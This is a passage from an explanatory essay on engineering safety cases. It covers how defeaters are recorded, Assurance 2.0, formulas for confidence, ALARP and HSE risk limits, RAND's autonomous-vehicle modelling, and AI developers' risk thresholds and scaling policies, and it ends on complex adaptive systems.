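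A defeater is of little use to later reviewers unless it is recorded. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they dismissed one. They drew up 16 criteria for a good record and put them into a standard card. For a small drone, the claim might be that it can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The card would record who raised the defeater and with what expertise, which flights it applies to, how serious it is, what the operator has done about it, what risk remains and what should prompt another review.

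Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but had not yet studied how well other engineers could use them. A card for H73 would have made it harder to hide that the hazard was open. But it would have made no difference to an adviser who didn't read the reports. Hundreds of cards could also easily become another thick document of the kind Haddon-Cave complained about.

### Assurance 2.0

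Bloomfield and Rushby combine these ideas in a stricter method that they call Assurance 2.0. It first requires the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one, whereas in many safety cases they only suggest it. If they don't guarantee it, the author has to add the missing claim. For example, to get from "coupling leaks are rare" to "fuel in the bay is rare", the author would have to add "fuel can enter the bay only from a coupling". That claim is false, and because it is written down, a mechanic can object to it.

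A reviewer should next weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that the Nimrod fleet's 30 years of flying had included no fires of this kind. If the design was safe, that record would be almost certain. If the design was dangerous enough to cause one such fire every 50 years on average, the chance of 30 years without one would still be e^(−30/50), or 55 per cent. The record would therefore be less than twice as likely for a safe design as for a dangerous one, and an observer who began with even odds should end up only about 65 per cent sure that the design was safe. The figure of 50 years is invented, but the example shows how a long record can seem like strong evidence while hardly distinguishing a safe design from a dangerous one.

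Finally, the author searches for defeaters and records the doubts that remain. Each doubt must be assessed for how much harm could follow if it turned out to be justified. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no reasonably foreseeable new information would overturn it.

This is demanding, and it would have exposed several of the gaps in the Nimrod case. Checking the logic alone would not have exposed the false statement about fire suppression, because the reasoning was valid and a working system in the bay would have reduced the risk. To find the error, someone had to open the panel and check whether the bay contained one.

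### Can confidence be a number?

A European regulator once told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the applicants' calculations of accident probabilities. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. Some researchers also want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the safety case itself.

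The obvious method is to give each claim a probability and combine them. If an argument depends on ten independent claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The reviewer should therefore expect about two in five such arguments to contain a false claim. This doesn't imply a 40 per cent chance of an accident, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it contains a mistake.

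Suppose a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer correctly judges each to be 95 per cent likely. If the claims may not be independent, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It is 50 per cent if at most one claim can be false at a time, because the ten 5 per cent chances of being false add up. It is 95 per cent if all ten depend on the same test rig, so that they are true or false together. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that the author never thought of.

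Researchers have proposed more sophisticated formulas for quantifying confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found cases where the results did not make sense.

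One of their examples had 21 hazards, each with good evidence that engineers had dealt with it. The formula put support for the safety claim at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence for one hazard from good to very bad, and the result fell only to 0.77 because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the change. Next they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the result dropped to 0.08.

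In another formula, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90 to 86 per cent. A third formula gave the highest score to a list of hazards written by one hopelessly incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the two had worked independently and had records of attending the training.

There was little evidence that the formulas work well in more ordinary cases, though they may. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments among the twelve proposals: an experiment with 31 master's students, and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. They suggested testing whether different people get similar answers when they apply a formula to the same argument, whether different reasonable arguments about the same system lead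 to similar answers, and whether, over many systems, higher scores go with fewer accidents.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, try to repair the foundations. They split a reviewer's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, they usually calculate

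belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

One result for a claim and one against it give 0.25 belief, 0.25 disbelief and 0.5 uncertainty. With 49 results on each side, belief and disbelief rise to 0.49 each, and uncertainty falls to 0.02. A single probability would be 50 per cent in both cases, so it would not distinguish a reviewer who knows almost nothing from one who has a serious conflict to investigate.

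The method then applies a different rule to each kind of step in the argument. When several claims must all be true, it multiplies the confidence in each. Independent evidence for the same claim reduces uncertainty, but the method only averages evidence from overlapping sources. For each step, the reviewer must also state how believable the conclusion would be if the premise were true and if it were false.

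These rules should prevent good evidence about 20 hazards from hiding bad evidence about another, because multiplying by a small number gives a small number. They do not by themselves solve the relabelling problem. If an analyst who is 95 per cent sure about one hazard splits it into 19, keeps the same figure for each and treats them as independent, the combined confidence falls to 38 per cent. It is also hard to decide how many pieces of evidence a code review should count as. Herd and colleagues support the method with a simple illustrative example, which is the kind of support Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient. For now, such numbers are probably more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether to approve the system.

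### Letting AI write or criticise the case

Language models can produce fluent arguments in seconds, and researchers have tried using them to both write and critique safety cases. Gohar and colleagues describe work in which a model suggests defeaters and people decide which to keep. They also describe work on whether models can review a whole case. They found that most research on identifying defeaters focused on the first version of a safety case, with little on later audits and maintenance.

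Using a model to criticise a safety case looks safer than using it to draft one. If a model suggests 50 defeaters and 45 are silly, an engineer spends an afternoon checking them and may gain five good questions. If a model drafts the case, a false statement in it may be as convincing as the Nimrod safety case's claim about fire suppression. A model given only the documents can't identify a bay that is missing its fire detectors, but it could flag a leak rate in one report that contradicts the maintenance records in another.

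Using one model to write a safety case and a second to review it may also give less independence than it appears to. When Ron and colleagues had coding agents from different companies write the same program, many made the same geometrical mistake. An AI author and an AI reviewer could overlook the same hazard, which would be a common-cause failure in the review.

Habli and colleagues also suggest that part of the benefit of a safety case may come from writing it by hand, which researchers often treat as a weakness, because the writing makes engineers think about how their system could fail. If so, a tool that produced an equally good document in a minute would remove some of the safety benefit. A fair test of any such tool would be to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many of them engineers find with and without the tool, as well as how many false alarms they have to read.

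### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Safety cases have been used for decades, but nobody has good evidence on whether they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, found little serious research on whether producing them improves safety more than spending the same effort on something else. They described the evidence as poor and warned that the field risked a crisis of legitimacy.

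NASA sponsored the fullest attempt to find out whether safety cases make systems safer. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of how different industries used assurance cases, which cover security and other properties as well as safety. According to Habli and colleagues, their second report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organises information better and makes it clearer who is responsible for what. But the results came from interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. Practitioners were often positive, but they had invested years in the method, and the people who signed off the Nimrod case might have been positive too.

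Comparing accident rates between industries is an unreliable way to judge safety cases. Leveson's 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore oil was dangerous long before it had safety cases, and Britain introduced them there because of a disaster, so the high accident rate may be a reason for using safety cases rather than a result of them. Leveson also pointed to civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which have excellent safety records without safety cases. They show that an industry can be very safe without safety cases, but both had decades of experience with similar machines, which a new technology lacks.

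Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence that safety cases work. Britain has a good record on workplace safety, but Leveson argued that its lead began at least a century before safety cases. Regulators also differ in staffing. In 2014 she counted about 60 American inspectors for 3,500 offshore installations, while Norway, which uses a process similar to safety cases, had about 100 staff for 105. If Norwegian platforms have fewer accidents, the higher staffing may be the reason. Leveson concluded that the United States could never hire enough experts to judge safety cases properly. That is a strong practical objection, but a shortage of inspectors can also undermine prescriptive rules, as it may have done before Piper Alpha.

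A controlled trial would avoid these problems but is hard to imagine. No company will pay to develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without. Different aircraft vary in too many other ways for a fair comparison, and most safety cases are confidential. Major accidents are also too rare to show whether safety cases work. Suppose that a disaster like Piper Alpha happened once in 50 years on average under the old rules and that safety cases halved the rate. The chance of 30 years without a disaster would be 55 per cent under the old rules and 74 per cent under the new ones, so even 30 years without one would be weak evidence that safety cases had helped.

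Researchers can more easily study the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help. Habli and colleagues recommend working out rival explanations, including unfavourable ones, and observing engineers to see which fits. One explanation is that writing the case reveals hazards early enough to change the design, as it did for the North Sea operator whose pipework lacked shutdown valves. Another is that the case reassures people and takes money from inspections. An experiment could give two groups of reviewers the same design with the same hidden faults, provide one group with a safety case and the other with a checklist, and compare how many faults each group finds. This would test Leveson's claim that a persuasive argument makes reviewers less likely to notice danger, though it wouldn't measure accidents.

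## How much risk can the benefits of a new technology justify?

A reviewer who accepts everything in a safety case must still decide whether the residual risk is low enough. Britain's test for this comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large amount of material fell from the side and killed him. According to the judgment, the wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and it contained a slippery layer that did not bind to the rock beside it.

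The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of underground roads. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", as the legal advice charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith interpreted those words as requiring the risk to be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk much the smaller. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

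This is the origin of ALARP, the rule that offshore operators had to satisfy after Piper Alpha. It is a thin legal basis for so much regulation. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act under which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now works. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance beyond Edwards.

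Some risks are too high for this weighing to begin. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions, and suggests these boundaries for the risk of death to one person:

| Yearly risk of death | Region |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
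| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A risk is "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, such as jobs or electricity, and trusts somebody to control it properly, even if not everyone would agree to it. HSE describes the figures as guidelines, and the upper limits rarely make a difference. For example, the yearly risk of death in construction in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

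### Pricing a safety measure

Suppose 500 workers at a plant each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. A new safety system would reduce this to 1 in 50,000 for the 20 years that the plant has left. On average, it would prevent

(1/20,000 − 1/50,000) × 500 × 20 = 0.3 deaths.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. Under ALARP, the company may have to spend more than that, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for "gross", but its nuclear inspectors start from factors proposed at a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public. With a factor of 3, the company would have to buy the system at any price up to £1.8 million.

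Most refinements to this calculation make little difference. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, and using that figure would raise the answer to about £2 million. Discounting future safety benefits at 1.5 per cent a year, the rate HSE recommends, would lower the original answer to about £1.5 million.

An error in the risk estimate matters far more. If the true risks are ten times higher than the company thinks, the system would prevent three deaths and be worth up to £18 million, but if they are ten times lower, it would be worth £180,000. A system that costs £5 million could therefore be worth far more or far less than its price. Accident records narrow the range for a familiar machine, but the analysts who worked on hydrogen ships had to use leak rates from natural gas.

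HSE makes the company bear this uncertainty. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious value, it can't reject a measure whose cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. By the same reasoning, a company whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten would have to buy the £5 million system or find better evidence. This seems fair, since the company is usually best placed to find the evidence, though it may be expensive for a new technology that is in fact quite safe. But if £300,000 of tests could settle the question, the company would have a good reason to run them.

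Uncertainty can also change which region a risk falls into. If the 500 people were neighbours of the plant, a risk of 1 in 20,000 would be tolerable, but a risk of 1 in 2,000 would be five times the limit for the public. HSE says that no calculation of costs and benefits can justify an intolerable risk.

ALARP gives little weight to how useful a technology is. Asquith's test weighs the risk against the cost of the safety measure, so a factory that makes insulin faces much the same standard as one that makes fireworks. HSE also ignores a company's size and finances, so a company cannot reject a measure because it cannot afford it. Usefulness does count when a hazard is essential to the product. If only a more dangerous component will do the job, HSE may have to accept it and ask how the company can control the danger.

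### Other rules for "safe enough"

Norled used a different rule for its hydrogen ferry, which had to be as safe as the diesel ferry it would otherwise have bought. For driverless cars, engineers call this kind of comparison a positive risk balance. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* defines it as a risk no higher than that of a human-driven car. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving was slightly stricter in 2017, since it wanted at least some expected reduction in harm.

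Comparative rules and ALARP can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an old machine kills 1 in 20,000 of its users each year and a new one kills 1 in 25,000. The new machine passes the comparison, but it fails ALARP if it lacks a £50 guard that would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000. Another new machine might be slightly more dangerous than the old one and so fail the comparison, but it could pass ALARP if it does a job the old one can't and already has every practicable safety measure.

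A comparison also needs the right baseline. A driverless taxi that works only on dry city streets should be compared with human drivers on those streets, not with a national average that includes icy country roads. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that both the European Union's regulation on automated vehicles and a United Nations regulation use human driving as the baseline, but only the European one ties the criteria to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The baseline may also include drunk drivers, so a car that beats the average could still be worse than a sober, careful driver.

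Medical regulators weigh a drug's benefits directly against its risks. They may approve a cancer drug that makes patients seriously ill, but would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. In one structured procedure, PrOACT-URL, the assessor works through the problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainties, attitude to risk and any linked decisions. Researchers have adapted it for showing that automated vehicles have a positive risk balance.

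The medical approach suits a technology whose benefits vary greatly between uses, because the regulator can approve one use and refuse another. It also requires evidence of benefit, which a ferry operator doesn't have to provide. But drug regulators can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and measure benefit and harm in the same trial, which few engineers can do. Most patients can also refuse the drug.

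### Looking for the answer in what people already accept

All these rules need somebody to decide what level of risk, or what trade-off, is acceptable. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to find out. He argued in *Social benefit versus technological risk* that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, the risks of long-established activities should show what people will tolerate.

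Starr estimated the risks and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, and also compared miners' accident rates with their wages. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three conclusions. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. The acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

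Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that it did not support the third-power law. They noted that a miner's wage mostly pays for ordinary work, not for danger. When they subtracted $2 an hour for that work, the remaining pay rose roughly linearly with risk. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting curve had a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve was based on four points, one of which had no estimated benefit, and without that point the power was about six. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave at most $100. With so few points, moving one could change the whole law. Otway and Cohen stressed that Starr had been cautious about these relationships and that other people had relied on them too much.

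Even with better data, the risks people live with would be weak evidence of how much risk they think is reasonable, because they may not know about a risk or may have no affordable alternative. For example, a miner who works for the only employer in his valley may think the job is too dangerous.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and swimming. Participants judged either the benefits or the risks, then how much safer each activity would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They considered most of the current risks too high, whereas most people should have been content with them if Starr was right that society had already found acceptable balances. Their ratings also showed little systematic relationship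 between an activity's existing risk and its benefit, but the level of risk they considered acceptable was higher for more beneficial activities.

Participants also rated each risk on nine scales, such as how new it was and how much control people had over it. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation. Dread was high for catastrophic and fatal risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online 35 years later with 83 Americans and found almost the same ranking, but dread mattered more. On a scale where the least risky item scored 10, participants gave nuclear power an average of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although motor vehicles kill many more people.

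Because a new technology is unfamiliar, people are likely to demand more safety from it than its death rate alone would suggest. It is unclear whether a regulator should meet this demand. If it spends £10 million to prevent one dreaded death when the same money could have prevented five ordinary ones, four more people die. But unfamiliarity is some evidence that the experts' numbers are wrong, and dread may reflect harms that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the loss of a whole town. As a compromise, HSE takes account of society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each, but it expects companies to allow for other public concerns only when its regulations or guidance call for it.

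### When someone else gets the benefit

In the coal mine, the owner would have paid for the timber, while Edwards faced the falling rock. A bias towards safety makes sense there because the party weighing the cost against the risk is not the one who might die. HSE's upper limits serve a similar purpose. HSE describes them as based on equity, meaning that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much other people gain. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers, a far smaller difference than Starr's factor of 1,000, though the split between workers and the public only roughly matches the one between voluntary and involuntary risk.

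A comparison of total risk doesn't protect people whose own risk rises. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians each year, and that driverless cars would kill 20 people in cars and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrians, many of whom can't afford a car, would be 50% more likely to be killed. For this reason among others, Koopman and Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test. They argue that an acceptable vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, avoiding negligent driving by the computer, and following the industry's safety standards. A car that ignores a stop sign would be negligent even if its overall record were excellent.

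ALARP would only partly protect the pedestrians. HSE gives the example of a fan that removes fumes from a workshop and blows them towards the neighbours. Since the hazard is the same, the added risk to the neighbours counts against the benefit to the workers, but the employer may still install the fan if the total risk falls. It would also have to do whatever else was reasonably practicable to protect the neighbours, perhaps by fitting a filter. Likewise, the car company would have to look for better ways to detect pedestrians, even after showing that it had reduced total deaths.

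A medical judgement is easier because the patient usually gets both the benefit and the side effects. Antibiotics are harder to judge because one patient gets the cure and another may catch the resistant bacteria that the treatment encouraged. Starr's method also works less well when the benefits and risks fall on different people, because national statistics can show that a country has tolerated a factory for 50 years without showing whether the people who lived beside it had any say.

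### Harm that cannot be undone

Most safety rules assume that people can learn from an accident and correct the technology. Starr thought society had found its balances between risk and benefit this way. If the first serious failure is permanent or kills a very large number of people, there may be no chance to correct the technology.

How much risk a technology's benefits can justify depends partly on whether it can be withdrawn. Suppose a new technology has a 95 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a year for 50 years, and a 5 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people a year instead. One year of study or use would reveal which. If the owner can withdraw the technology, releasing it now saves about 4,700 lives on average, 45 more than studying it for a year first. If nobody can withdraw it after release, releasing it now saves only 2,250 on average, while waiting still saves about 4,655. Even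 the irreversible release has a positive expected benefit, but waiting is much better because the owner can find out whether the technology is harmful before making a commitment that nobody can reverse.

There is a good argument for delaying a new technology as a precaution, but it works only if someone learns something during the delay. If the danger would show up only in use, a year's delay achieves nothing, and a small trial that the owner can stop would be more useful. Precaution also has to apply to withholding a technology as well as to using it, because a ban on a vaccine, for example, can do irreversible harm too.

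ALARP is awkward to apply to rare disasters, because it involves multiplying the harm by a very small probability. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and seriously injure 100. Analysts estimate that this would happen once in 100,000 years. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283, or about £93,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. That may be right if the estimate is sound, but if the true frequency were once in 1,000 years, the larger figure would be about £9.3 million. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but severe events.

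HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents at a major industrial site. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of risk, such as a burst dam. It also found no agreed way to weigh irreversible effects on future generations.

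A rule that compares the new technology with the old one has the same problem. If the old technology causes frequent small accidents and the new one could cause a single enormous one, the average number of deaths may be the same. But people can soon check the old technology's average against experience, while they may not find out whether the new one's is right until it is too late.

### When waiting also costs lives

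Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND modelled what would happen if regulators allowed driverless cars early or waited until they were nearly perfect. They produced 500 scenarios by varying factors such as how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how much people drove.

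In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90 per cent safer, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of the miles Americans travel. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

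The initial 10 per cent safety improvement contributes little to this result. If driverless cars did 1 per cent of the driving, they would save about 37 of the 370 or so people whom human drivers would have killed over those miles. Most of the lives are saved later, because cars that drive more miles improve faster and people adopt them sooner. The argument therefore depends on whether improvement requires wide use. Kalra and Groves considered it implausible that developers could make the cars nearly perfect with simulations and a small supervised fleet, but if developers could, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths.

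RAND's argument also depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell, and the earlier calculations on test driving show how many miles it would take to measure this directly. A mistake does less harm while the fleet is small. If cars that turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous did 1 per cent of the driving, they would kill 37 extra people a year, which is terrible but far fewer than if they did most of the driving. RAND's reasoning therefore supports an early start more strongly than a rapid rollout.

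Kalra thought a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She did not conclude that regulators should approve the cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the research.

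Of the other two hard cases, reversibility is less of a problem for RAND's argument than the distribution of risk. Releasing driverless cars is fairly reversible because a company can ground its fleet overnight, so early release is less dangerous than it would be for an organism that reproduces. Nobody has to be worse off on average if the cars start out safer for every group of road users, but if they start out more dangerous, people will be killed in the first years so that others can be safer decades later. Forecasting that 1.1 million lives will be saved does not entitle a company to make that exchange on other people's behalf.

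Harm from delay also counts under ALARP, though a company can easily overlook it. If a hospital waits three years for a safer version of a scanner, patients whose tumours go undetected in the meantime don't appear in the scanner's accident record. An assessor should weigh the harm to them against the harm the current scanner would cause. But a developer has a commercial interest in finding that delay is deadly, so its estimate of lives lost to delay needs as much evidence as its estimate of the scanner's risk.

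### Risk thresholds for AI

Developers of AI models also have to decide when a risk is too high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

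These thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas HSE's limits concern how likely people are to die. Capability is easier to test, because there is no record from which to calculate how often a model's help will lead to an attack, and that depends on what strangers intend. But a capability threshold only establishes when a developer has to act. Someone still has to decide whether the model is safe enough, and OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number.

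A numerical limit on the risk from AI would be hard to meet. If HSE's limit for industrial sites were scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 1,000 people would be intolerable if it were likely more than once in 100,000 years. HSE has not proposed this for AI, and applying its figure to a technology sold worldwide would first require a political decision. No developer has evidence that could show it meets such a limit, but a public limit would at least make clear how far the evidence falls short.

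### The risk that one more model adds

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what exists without it. OpenAI's framework partly builds this into its thresholds by measuring a model's help to a weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed, so a model does not seem safer merely because other companies have since released dangerous ones. However, another clause lets the baseline move by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

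Anthropic went further in 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, according to the critic thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's reason was that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. In its regular risk reports, the company is supposed to acknowledge openly when a model poses a high absolute risk but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic still promised to be more cautious if it were in the lead, and intended at least to match any strong safety measures its competitors had.

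Companies that use marginal reasoning can overlook a risk they create together, even though the reasoning is hard to fault as advice to any one of them. Suppose ten equally capable models are on the market, a terrorist needs only one, and having any of them available creates a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year. Withdrawing one model would not lower that chance. Each company can therefore correctly calculate that its own model adds no risk, although the ten companies together have created all of it.

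The comparison with a competitor's model resembles Norled's comparison with a diesel ferry, but the public had accepted diesel ferries after decades of experience and has not accepted the competitor's model in that way. The comparison would not satisfy HSE either, since HSE warns companies that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of ALARP.

The argument also depends on whether the other companies would really carry on, and whether a leading company's release makes them hurry. A company with an interest in the answers is poorly placed to judge either. thezvi objected that the new policy had no gate that a model must pass before release, and that it relied on Anthropic both to make a strong argument and to judge its strength. A company that badly wants to release a model can always write a safety case that it finds convincing. He also worried that Anthropic had stopped maintaining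 its practical ability to pause. He was sympathetic to the defence that nobody yet knows where all the red lines should be, but thought it a bad sign if a company could not name any.

If competition causes the problem, the remedy has to bind the competitors as well. In November 2026 OpenAI called for shared standards based on two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI systems become, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

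OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which set it back against its competitors. This is evidence that a company can pause alone, but the setback also suggests why it might be reluctant to do so again. If every serious competitor accepted shared limits, pausing would set a company back less, and companies would lose the excuse that somebody else will release the model anyway.

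The proposal is much less developed than HSE's framework. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers could compare perplexity more easily than estimates of catastrophe, but it measures ability rather than danger. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI has not said what score that threshold should be, or who could stop a company from crossing it.

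## What changes when a system adapts to its surroundings?

A limit on risk, whether HSE's or OpenAI's, protects people only while the system behaves as it did when assessed. A steel post carries its load the same way whatever rules the bridge's owner adopts, but drivers, companies and teams of AI agents react to new rules and to each other, so a system approved in March may work differently by June.

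A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change in response to one another and to their surroundings. Having many parts does not by itself make a system complex. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) gives an aircraft as an example of a system that is complicated but not complex. Engineers who know its parts and their interactions can in principle predict what it will do, and it stays the same kind of system unless someone modifies it. A system is complex if some of its behaviour would surprise even people with that knowledge. A multinational company is complex, and it may gradually move from selling products to selling services. Small systems can be complex too. The paper includes the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. It is complex but not adaptive, because its rules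 never change.

The label also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. An airliner alone is complicated, but an airliner together with its pilots, its airline and its regulator can adapt.

### What an ordinary safety case takes for granted

Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists seven things that a safety argument usually depends on, including the design, the environment, the list of hazards and the estimates of risk. It notes that all seven can change and often do. Adaptation causes particular trouble for four common assumptions.

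One assumption behind a safety case is that the system stays as its designers left it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes software that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and the system disconnects the network if it becomes unreliable. In clear, dry weather, operators might delay the disconnection a little so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. When nothing bad happens, the delay becomes normal, and the operators relax other precautions too. Denney and Pai call this practical drift and compare it to speeding to keep up with traffic. Each change may be reasonable, but together they use up the safety margin, and the lack of accidents hides the loss.

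Safety cases also tend to assume that the environment does not react to the system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the counterexample of software that predicts where crime will happen. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police start by sending 60 of their 100 patrols to one of them. Officers make arrests where they patrol, so about 60 per cent of the arrests happen in that district. Software trained on those arrests recommends sending 60 patrols there again. The prediction looks accurate because the patrols produce the arrests that match it, and no test of the software alone would reveal the problem.

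Teams in hazard workshops assume they can list the hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team works from a drawing of the system, but nobody has a drawing of a system that formed by accident as hospitals, foreign factories and freight companies came to depend on one another. Some hazards also don't exist until the parts have adapted, so a team couldn't find them before launch even in a perfect workshop.

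Finally, safe parts don't always make a safe whole, though engineers often assume they do. The Millennium Bridge was strong enough and each pedestrian was harmless, but the pedestrians together made it sway.

### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that neural networks are adaptive systems, like markets, ecosystems and cultures. A network has a huge number of connections, and training adjusts the strength, or weight, of each one in response to the others. Larger networks show abilities that nobody designed. They often learn several copies of the same function, so disabling one copy may have little effect. Steinhardt thought direct attempts to control such systems tend to fail, as when a city builds roads to relieve congestion and new drivers fill them.

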